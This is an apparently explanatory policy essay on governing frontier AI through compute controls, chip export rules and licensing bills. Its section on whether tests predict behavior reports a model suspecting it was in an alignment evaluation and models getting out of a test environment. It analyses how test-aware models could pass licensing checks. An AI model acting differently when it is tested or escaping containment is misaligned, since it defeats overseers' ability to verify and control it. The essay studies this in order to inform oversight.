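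A government can also require reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order, no longer in force, required companies to report large computing clusters and frontier training runs. Rules modeled on banks' customer checks would require cloud providers to identify who is renting their chips and report unusually large jobs. Providers already track each customer's chip-hours for billing.

A chip registry would record every transfer of an advanced chip, from the factory to the latest owner, so that an auditor could notice when chips went missing. The registry gives the place where a chip should be, and a location check tests whether it is there. A trusted server at a known site sends the chip a question that only that chip can answer, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light:

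maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time / 2

A chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because networks are often slow, but it gives an inspector a reason to visit.

Allocating means steering chips towards some users and away from others. Governments do this when they pay for university computing and when they refuse export licenses. Sastry and colleagues also discuss a "compute reserve", an authority that would buy most of the world's cutting-edge AI chips at market prices and release them at whatever pace it judged safe. This is somewhat like how a central bank manages the money supply. The reserve could slow the whole field without banning anything. They note that power over the pace of an entire technology is "one that society rarely entrusts to policymakers".

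A regulator could enforce its rules by having cloud providers require a safety audit before a very large job and end access for customers who break the rules. Other proposals would build enforcement into the chip. A chip might need a digital license that the regulator renews periodically, and slow down or stop when the license expires. It might exchange data at full speed with only a fixed group of other chips, which would make it useless for a frontier cluster. Or a large training run might start only after several parties had authorized it, much as some nuclear weapons have locks that no single person can open.

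Sastry and colleagues call these on-chip measures "highly speculative" and warn that hackers could hijack a remote off switch. Reporting, customer checks and export licenses need no new hardware, so a government could rely on them now.

### What a training run looks like from outside

Koonin argues that governments cannot observe AI development. He writes that a national AI program has no "unique observable footprint" and that a data center that trains language models differs from one that forecasts the weather "only in degree, not in kind". He adds that a bedroom can now be a laboratory.

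An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice it spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a reasonable figure for useful work is 4 × 10^14. The number of chips a developer needs is then:

chips = training compute / (4 × 10^14 × length of the run in seconds)

Training Koonin's example, a model with 70 billion parameters, takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. One chip does 3.1 × 10^21 useful operations in 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), so finishing the run in that time takes about 2,000 chips. The table compares this run with one of 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's legal threshold. The table's figures are based on the assumption that each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour.

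| | Koonin's example | A larger run |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Length of the run | 90 days | 100 days |
| Chips | About 2,000 | About 290,000 |
| Power | About 3 megawatts | About 400 megawatts |
| Rent | About $9 million | About $1.4 billion |

Koonin is right about the smaller run. Three megawatts is an unremarkable load for a data center, and a big cloud company could house 2,000 chips in part of one building without anybody outside noticing. (A bill of $9 million does rule out most bedrooms.)

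The larger run would be harder to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 of the world's data centers were even in the 100-megawatt class in 2023. Epoch AI found no single site with the computing power of 290,000 H100s until June 2025. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a 290,000-H100 site is no longer extraordinary, but nobody builds one without being noticed.

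Outsiders can learn a lot about a data center from satellite pictures, even in a country that doesn't invite them in. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used commercial satellite pictures to study a campus in Inner Mongolia belonging to the Chinese chip designer Huawei. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. They ruled out one zone as a site for AI servers, which give off far more heat than ordinary ones, because its roofs had few cooling towers. The other two zones had four finished buildings with dense cooling equipment. They estimated from the type, size and number of the cooling units that the four buildings could supply their computers with 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a tower and blurred fan blades suggested that buildings were in use.

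To get from power to chips, they had to use estimates of Huawei's sales and of when each building opened. They concluded that three buildings were running about 113,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips, equal to about 81,000 H100s. The 90 percent interval is wide, from 36,000 to 141,000, but even the upper end is less than half of what the 10^27 run needs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on data center growth, because company announcements alone are not reliable enough. Governments might also use the images to verify compliance with a treaty.

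Koonin's use of the word "unique" is still partly justified. A satellite picture can show that a building probably holds AI chips, but not whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The operator can usually tell, because a cluster that serves customers constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on the site. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without some kind of customer checks. A regulator can therefore find the largest sites from outside, but needs the operator's records to learn what happens in them.

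The smaller run is also large enough to train a model close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which nearly matched GPT-5, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate, slightly less than Koonin's example. About 1,900 chips could have done that in 90 days. The estimate leaves out failed experiments and any help from stronger models' outputs, so the whole project took more compute. Still, physical size will reveal a developer who is advancing the frontier much more reliably than one who is following close behind.

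### US chip controls since 2022

The American controls are the largest test of compute governance so far. They are meant to keep Chinese companies from getting the computing power to develop and run frontier models. They have expanded "in fits and starts", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide, with different terms for different groups of countries. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it also loosened the controls on China. The Commerce Department began to review sales of the H200, an H100 with more and faster memory, case by case instead of refusing them by default.

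A Council on Foreign Relations analysis opposed such sales. It calculated that a hypothetical sale of three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than Chinese factories could produce until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, remained off limits.

Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad. BIS (2026), a Commerce Department bureau, issued a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 to keep companies from getting around the chip controls through data centers in third countries. A seller now needs a license if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also requires licenses for most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is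 American. Data centers that already served companies headquartered in the embargoed countries have 90 days to get a license.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is around 760 H100s, well below the 2,000 chips in Koonin's example. The threshold can be this low because the rule relies on what sellers and operators know about their customers, so no one has to detect the cluster from outside.

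Moonshot will probably be the first company affected. In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of acquiring servers with banned Blackwell chips and of using others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports that Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Two days before the accusation, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reported that Moonshot was turning away new subscribers because it had too few chips to serve them.

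In the week of the new rule, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses overseas chips entirely. If so, the rule could considerably lengthen the lag of Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model of 2026. It is too early to tell, because Moonshot published that model's weights on 4 November, two weeks before the rule took effect, and the lags measured so far reflect the older, leakier controls.

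### How much has leaked

The worst known failure was at the chipmaker TSMC. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) reports that TSMC made about 3 million chip dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) for a Chinese company that turned out to be acting for Huawei. Together, the dies had the computing power of about a million H100s. RAND blames a lack of basic checks at TSMC.

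Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips and 600,000 older 910B chips by the end of March 2026. A 910C contains two dies and a 910B contains one, so these chips required about 2.4 million dies. TSMC's dies alone would have been enough for all of them if few were defective.

When RAND wrote, even the highest estimates of smuggling were in the tens of thousands of chips. Prosecutors now allege smuggling on a larger scale, in charges that no court has yet tested. CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* reports that on 8 December 2026 they charged a Chinese executive with conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China. Shalev's (2026) *FBI Charges a Multibillion-Dollar Plot to Ship Nvidia Chips to China* reports that, according to the indictment, he paid for the servers on behalf of Megaspeed, a cloud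 company in Singapore, and its customers.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Executives Give Conflicting Accounts of Megaspeed Sales Halt* (2026) values the servers at more than $2.5 billion. Assuming each chip and its share of a server cost $50,000, that sum would buy 50,000 chips. If they were all Blackwells, they would have more computing power than everything running at Horinger.

The Megaspeed affair had already brought Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, before Congress in early December. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in October 2025. Its general counsel said he told Huang "right away", while Huang said he learned of it much later. The Senate Banking Committee scheduled its own hearing with Huang for 10 December, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was due to testify on the 17th. The dispute over when Huang found out matters for the November rule, because a seller needs a license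 only if it has "knowledge" of where the chips will end up. This gives sellers some reason not to ask, unless the law also requires them to find out.

Despite the leaks, China remains far behind in computing power. Cottier and Bye estimate that Horinger has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee and the largest in the world. They searched China's main data-center regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. At the rates in the worked example, Colossus 2 could finish the 10^27 run in about 25 days, while Horinger would need almost a year.

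Yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. The controls seem to have limited the quality of these models far less than the number of experiments Chinese developers can run and the number of customers they can serve, as with Moonshot's waiting subscribers. This is disappointing for anyone who hoped to keep a particular capability out of China, but better for those who worry about what a state or company could do with millions of copies of a model.

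### Chinese chips

Export controls give China a strong reason to build its own chip supply chain, and they would stop working if China no longer needed foreign chips. Sastry and colleagues list this among the risks of the approach. Chinese chips are already catching up on some measures. Epoch AI found that their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, rose about 24 percent a year from 2017 to 2025, faster than that of Western chips. Nvidia's B200 still had almost twice the bandwidth of Huawei's 910C.

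China's larger problem is the quantity of chips it can make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, multiply the power of each chip by the number produced and find that Huawei makes about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. They expect Huawei to make substantial progress by 2030 but think it is unlikely to catch up, because the controls restrict what it most needs to expand.

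High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit for now. Epoch AI expects Chinese production to rise quickly, so that by 2028 Nvidia will have only 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei. But by then Nvidia will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte as Huawei does, which implies that Huawei's output would be around 1 percent of Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

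Forecasts like these depend on the controls staying in place, and the loosening of January 2026 shows that they may not. They also depend on Chinese engineers not finding a way around the bottleneck. Huawei plans to fit more into each chip by stacking circuits in layers, but Epoch AI does not expect the first such AI chip until 2030. So the objection may be right about the 2030s, but for the next few years China's own factories look unable to replace what the controls keep out.

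### Cheaper training and training over many sites

As algorithms improve, a developer needs fewer chips for the same result. Suppose a capability takes a training run of 10^27 FLOP today, which requires 290,000 chips and 400 megawatts and is large enough for satellites to find. If the compute needed falls by a factor of three a year, a developer could reach the same capability in three years with about 11,000 chips and 15 megawatts. In five years, even if chips got no faster, the run would take about 1,200 chips, fewer than in Koonin's example, and would fit into part of an ordinary data center.

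Sastry and colleagues accept this but point to the performance effect, in which the developers with the most chips move on to greater capabilities that again require enormous clusters. Chip controls can therefore keep up with the frontier, but they become less effective each year at restricting any fixed capability. If a danger requires only a fixed level of skill, the controls delay it by a few years at most.

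A developer might also divide a run among many smaller data centers, but the usual training method makes this difficult. Each chip processes its own share of a batch of text, then all the chips pool their results and adjust the weights together before the next batch. This happens many thousands of times in a run, and ordinary connections between distant sites are too slow for it. Newer methods greatly reduce the traffic between sites by letting each one train its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps before they combine their results.

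So far, these methods have been publicly shown to work only at a modest scale. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on chips in several countries. Training the 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth as much as the 10^27 run.

If distributed training methods improve, satellites and power meters will become less useful, because no single site will need to stand out. But somebody still has to buy or rent the same 290,000 chips for a divided run, so a regulator who tracks sales and customers can add up what one developer controls, wherever the chips are. The November rule already does this when it counts linked data centers as one. Wider use of distributed training would therefore make registries and customer checks more important.

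### Compute caps and new ideas

Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, which require chips, so a government might be able to slow this improvement by limiting how many chips researchers may use. Barnett (2025) tested this idea against the history of the field in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 innovations that developers had used in pre-training two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, he used the original paper to estimate the total computation in its experiments and the speed of the hardware. He then asked how many would have fallen below various caps.

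Even severe caps would have allowed about half of the innovations, whether they limited total computation to the amount OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model, or limited hardware to eight H100s, which fit in a single server. Google researchers developed the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, on one machine with eight much older chips. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and their inventors could prove that they worked without training a model. Some of these still required a large cluster for a short test. ZeRO, a method for spreading a model across many chips, for example, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

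Barnett concludes that caps alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in China. This matters to anyone hoping to stop the cost of training from falling, but Barnett's method has gaps. Published papers rarely report failed experiments, and a technique that works in a small model may need expensive tests before a developer trusts it in a large one. The list also omits secret techniques and all post-training. Counting these would probably make caps look more effective. But researchers with fewer chips would use them more carefully, so caps would achieve less than the simple count suggests.

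Inventing a better method also doesn't give a researcher the compute to train the largest models. Someone with eight H100s might invent an architecture as important as the transformer, but at 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second each, those chips would need almost 10,000 years to carry out the 10^27-operation training run. Caps and export controls can therefore limit who trains the largest models, even if they do nothing to stop researchers from finding better methods.

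A cap strict enough to block half the innovations on Barnett's list would apply to any university department with more than one server. Sastry and colleagues advise governments not to regulate computing on that scale, partly because monitoring it would threaten people's privacy. Looser caps may have more effect in future. The computation behind the more demanding innovations has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and hardware speed about 2.1-fold. Barnett projects that if those trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will take around 1,000 H100s, so a cap at that level might slow research without restricting small laboratories.

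## Licensing: permission before training or release

A licensing authority would examine particular models or companies and could refuse to license the dangerous ones, whereas chip controls and compute caps limit how much computing a developer can do, whatever it is building. Members of Congress proposed several licensing schemes in 2026.

### What makes a rule a license

A licensing rule would require a developer to get permission before releasing a model, which registration, transparency duties and liability do not. Registration requires the developer to tell the government that it exists and what it is building. Transparency duties require it to publish its safety plans and test results, and liability makes it pay for harm after the fact.

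A power to block releases has the opposite default from licensing. If an overworked agency fails to answer, a developer that needs a license has to wait, while one that faces only a possible block can go ahead. American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 statute, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a manufacturer applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had to keep asking for more data to restart the 60 days. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in countries that had allowed it. In 1962 Congress changed the default, and since then companies have needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

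Some proposals for AI are weaker than the 1938 law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework in which the federal testing center, CAISI, must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the requirement would have force only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

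### Training, release and operation

A license to train is the only kind that takes effect before the model exists, when there is nothing to steal or misuse. But the licensing authority has to decide without knowing what the model will be able to do. It can look at the planned compute, the developer's security and the behavior of earlier models. It could also approve the run in stages, with tests of the partly trained model at each one.

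With a release license, the examiner can test a finished model, but much can go wrong before release. Such a license would probably have done nothing about the July break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models got out of a test environment.

The word "release" also needs a definition. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification or copying. It excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. Under this definition, thousands of a company's own engineers could work with a model that the company had never deployed. This is a large gap now that AI writes most of the code at the leading companies.

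A license to operate covers the whole company, as a bank's charter does. It would suit the entity-based approach of Ball and Ramakrishnan, and the regulator could attach conditions on security, internal use and staffing. But revoking the license shuts the business down, and a regulator will hesitate to do that to a company with hundreds of millions of users. The regulator therefore also needs the power to impose fines and temporary restrictions.

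### The parts of a scheme

Any of these licenses needs a trigger, a standard, an examiner, a power to refuse and a way to appeal. The July text of the FRONTIER Act shows how much depends on the details, although it would not have required a license for each model.

Its requirements depend on a developer's training compute, revenue and AI spending. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, any developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit. A "very large" one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would also be assessed by an independent verification organization, a private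 examiner licensed by the Commerce Department.

The department could raise these thresholds but not lower them. It could therefore exempt harmless models as compute gets cheaper, but it could not cover models below 10^26 if better algorithms gave them dangerous capabilities.

Under the bill, a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk. Drug regulators make a similar judgment about one drug and one disease. For a general-purpose model, the examiner would have to add up the benefits of every use, and the total could outweigh a very large risk. Suppose a model is expected to add $100 billion to the economy and has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected loss is only $10 billion, so the model passes. An authority unwilling to accept such odds would need a fixed limit on the risk, whatever the benefits.

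The examiner can be a government agency or a licensed private firm. An authority's power to refuse approval is more useful if it can also grant partial approval. For example, it might let a company offer a model through its own servers but not publish the weights, or allow only approved cybersecurity defenders to use a model with strong hacking skills.

An appeal protects a company from mistakes and political favoritism, but somebody has to decide whether the developer may release the model while the appeal is pending. If the model stays off the market, a wrongly refused developer may lose months of sales in a field where rivals release new models every few weeks. If the developer may release it, the authority can win the case too late to prevent harm, particularly if the developer has published the weights.

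### What makes applicants submit

A drug company applies to the FDA because it cannot recover the cost of a drug without selling it openly for years. Pharmacies and hospitals will not stock an unapproved drug, and insurers will not pay for it. Aircraft makers depend on their customers in much the same way, because an airline could hardly finance or insure a plane it was not allowed to fly. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, and each aircraft also needs a certificate of airworthiness.

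Banks apply because a charter brings them things that only the state can provide, and Koonin argued that an AI laboratory needs nothing comparable.

He is wrong about developers that sell access to closed models. They want American customers, and a company can't secretly sell a chatbot to millions of people. A release license for such a company would work much like drug approval. But controlling market access doesn't let the authority control training or internal use, because the developer isn't selling anything at that stage. The nearest equivalent of a bank's charter for training and internal use is access to computing power. Congress could forbid cloud companies and chip sellers from supplying a very large training run unless the developer had a license. A developer with its own data center would still need new chips every year or two.

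Developers that give their weights away have the least need for customers. They can publish a model once and never deal with the licensing authority again, so enforcing the license depends on the threat of penalties against people and property within the country.

### From the 2023 paper to Amodei's proposal

Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a licensing agency to a Senate committee in May 2023. That July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) set out the case in detail. Its authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics, and not all of them endorsed every claim.

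Anderljung and colleagues describe three problems. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly and go undetected, a developer cannot reliably prevent the misuse of a model it has released, and capabilities can spread quickly. The last two closely resemble the premises about general purpose and copying, but Anderljung and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from them, which is that if nobody can control a model after release, it should be examined beforehand.

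"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" calls for safety standards, a way to enforce them, and registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing. Licensing is one option for enforcement, and the paper is more confident about licensing release than about licensing development. Depending on the risk assessment, a model could be released without restrictions, released with safeguards, or not released at all. The paper also suggests that developers avoid large jumps in capability between models, which would give examiners a better chance of anticipating problems. It admits that its definition of a frontier model is too imprecise for a statute.

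Legislators did not adopt licensing, although California's vetoed SB 1047 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) summarizes a bill in Congress that would have had the Department of Energy set up a testing program within 90 days. The bill's text on Congress.wiki shows that licensing would have come later, if at all, since the program's results would first have informed a plan that recommended licensing requirements and other forms of oversight.

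Anthropic was among the companies that wanted to wait. Amodei explains in his June 2026 essay that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them, so a strict law might have imposed useless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He changed his mind largely because of the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview. He now compares frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, which the economy needs but which can kill many people if badly designed.

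Amodei's proposal limits the tests to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could bring on the other dangers sooner. The examiner could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. The government could block a release only because of these four risks, and the law would need protections against political favoritism. Amodei also wants the government to be able to reverse a release. He adds that AI may later resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than airplanes, and might then need stricter rules.

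This proposal was ambitious compared with others made in June. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) describes a House draft from the same month that would, for three years, have overridden state laws on developing AI models. The draft relied on private audits after training, and IAPP's *A view from DC* points out that it gave no federal agency a veto over releases.

### The bills pending in December 2026

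After the Hugging Face break-in, members of Congress became more willing to consider a government veto over AI models. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) described a bill in July that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. By September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and give AI companies a legal duty of care, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). That draft would still have overridden state laws.

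Three stronger bills followed. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December, and Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Representative Lori Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

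| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Power over release | A developer needs approval for each advanced model | The Commerce Secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | The government can block dangerous models |
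| Safety standard | The model must win approval | The government sets binding standards | No binding federal standards |

Only the MONITOR Act is a full licensing scheme, because by default it bars developers from releasing models. The SAFE AI Act has a weaker default but covers more of what companies do. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them internally, and CAISI could require a developer to limit how fast its models' capabilities grew. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, something a release license alone could not do.

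The FRONTIER Act also covers internal use, but only in emergencies. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the July version would have let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have had to make that finding in writing, but could have issued a provisional order first. The July text also counts any loss of control of a frontier model as a reportable incident, so it would probably have covered a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which New York's narrower definition might miss.

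A fourth bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would prohibit some AI systems instead of licensing them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September. Reason magazine wrote in November that the act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, and would pause advanced AI development. Because the pause applies to development, a company could not avoid it by keeping a model in-house. The act would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason argues that the listed traits already describe existing AI, in which case the act would ban products that people use every day.

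The bills also differ in how soon they would take effect. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other duties would begin after 18 months. The FRONTIER Act's July text allowed 180 days for the main regulations and a year for developers to publish frameworks and hire auditors. At the lags measured in 2026, open-weight models would have time to match today's best closed models and then improve for most of another year before the SAFE AI Act's 18 months ended.

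Any bill that has not passed lapses when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and may have to weaken it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which follows state bills up to June 2026, finds that the strictest failed while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has been approving releases informally, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

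### Relocation and lost innovation

Opponents of licensing expect developers to move abroad or publish their weights. Moving would not help a company that wants American customers, because the authority can require a license for any model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, just as Swiss drug companies need the FDA's approval to sell there. A company that left would also need chips and electricity in its new country, and most of the computing power added since 2022 has gone to the United States. A license to train is easier to avoid than a license to release, because a developer could train abroad and apply only when the model was ready to sell.

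Publishing the weights in protest would be expensive for a company that makes its money by selling access to them. The threat is more realistic from a developer that earns its money elsewhere, such as from cloud services or advertising. Congress could make publication without a license illegal, but an American court might find the law unconstitutional. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged the rule that he needed a license to publish encryption code. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the rule was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before the court settled the question. A developer would certainly argue that weights are speech too, though this is harder to defend than it is for code because nobody can read weights.

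Critics at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and elsewhere expect licensing to reduce innovation. Evidence from drug approval gives them some support. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 rules had cut the number of new drugs reaching Americans by more than half. Other economists dispute how much of the fall the law caused, but approval rules could plausibly have this effect. An official who approves a harmful product gets the blame, while nobody notices the patients who would have benefited from a product that never appeared. Amodei makes a similar complaint about drug regulation, which he says typically takes a drug candidate seven or eight years to get through.

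A review that long would be impractical for AI. If open-weight models catch up in four to seven months, a closed model that waited even a year for approval would be behind models that anyone could download by the time it was released. A licensing authority would therefore have to decide in weeks. A short delay for a handful of companies would be a far smaller burden than the drug rules were. The July FRONTIER Act would have required outside assessments only from developers that had spent at least $10 billion in three years, so it would not have affected start-ups or universities. But a threshold that high also misses smaller developers whose models are dangerous, and lowering it strengthens the critics' case.

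### Capture and capacity

Economists say an industry has captured its regulator when the regulator serves the companies it is supposed to control. A licensing requirement is especially useful to established companies because it can keep new competitors out.

In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The list does not include automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's June proposal.

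In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft after safety advocates objected. The episode shows that a company can favor licensing in principle and still propose a version that suits its business. It also suggests that publicity can partly correct this, since Anthropic agreed to revise the draft within days of the leak.

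Capture can also happen through the examiners. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Supporters of licensed private examiners think competition will keep the examiners honest. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that developers will avoid an examiner with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, and that the Commerce Department can revoke the license of one that does biased or shoddy work.

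The first half of that argument is weak. A developer that chooses and pays its own examiner has reason to prefer one that is lenient, as well as fast and cheap. Rating agencies competed for banks' business in the same way before the 2008 financial crisis, and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that soon collapsed. The threat of losing a license is more persuasive. Under the House's July text, the department would have to revoke an examiner's license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the examiner had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. But by then the harm may have happened. It would be simpler for the government to assign examiners and collect the fees itself.

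The licensing agency could also employ the examiners itself. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that because there are only about five frontier laboratories, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of examiners. Examiners who work inside a company for years may come to see things its way, so the agency would have to rotate them.

Government testing worsens the staff shortage. Google released four models in seven weeks in the autumn of 2026, a rate of about 30 a year. If one team needed six weeks to examine a model and worked 48 weeks a year, it could examine eight, so Google alone would need almost four teams. An authority could examine fewer models by exempting small updates, but it would first have to work out which updates were small.

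Legislators have paid little attention to this. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the July bill established its regulator in one line of its definitions. That official would have had 180 days to write rules for safety frameworks, set up licensing for examiners and decide which changes to a model require a new assessment. The June House draft at least proposed $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029.

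Money is the easiest part to fix. Drug companies pay the FDA more than $4 million with each full application. A fee of 1 percent on a training run that cost $1.4 billion would bring in $14 million, enough to pay a good team for a year at industry salaries. Experienced people are harder to find, and many of them own shares in the companies they would examine.

### Whether tests predict behavior

A license based on tests is worth little if a model behaves differently when it isn't being tested. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This doesn't prove that the suspicion made the model behave well, but if it did, the licensing authority couldn't rely on the test to show how the model acts when it doesn't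 suspect one.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let *p* be the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that fail the test, and *f* the share of safe models that fail it by mistake. The chance that a model is dangerous even though it has passed is:

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that one safe model in ten fails the licensing test. If the test catches 90 percent of dangerous models, a model that passes has about a 1 percent chance of being dangerous. If it catches half, the chance is about 6 percent. If dangerous models can detect the test and fail no more often than safe ones, the chance stays at 10 percent. The authority's approval would then be no evidence of safety, but the public might still trust it.

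The problem is worst for tests of a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. Tests of ability are more robust. A model can't pass a hard hacking test by accident, so success is good evidence of the skill. If it fails, examiners can retrain it to perform as well as it can and see whether the skill appears. They need either the weights or a developer willing to do the retraining, which is one reason to put evaluators inside the company.

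Tests of tendencies also still reveal at least some bad behavior. OpenAI, for example, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in alignment tests. An authority could also use records from a month or two of use by the company's own staff, when the model had fewer cues that it was being tested. The license would then have to allow limited internal use before the final decision.

Even an accurate test result applies only to the model as it was on the day of the test. Goemans and colleagues showed how much tools and extra thinking time can add to a model's capabilities later. A renewable license partly solves this problem for closed models, because the authority can examine them again and withdraw its approval, but it can't effectively reverse its approval of an open-weight model once the weights are released.

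### Three models and one license

Suppose Congress requires a license to release any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether the developer sells access or publishes the weights. The licensing authority can refuse a license, attach conditions to it or revoke it, and can forbid American cloud companies from hosting an unlicensed model. Suppose also that three developers finish models that can break into well-defended company networks.

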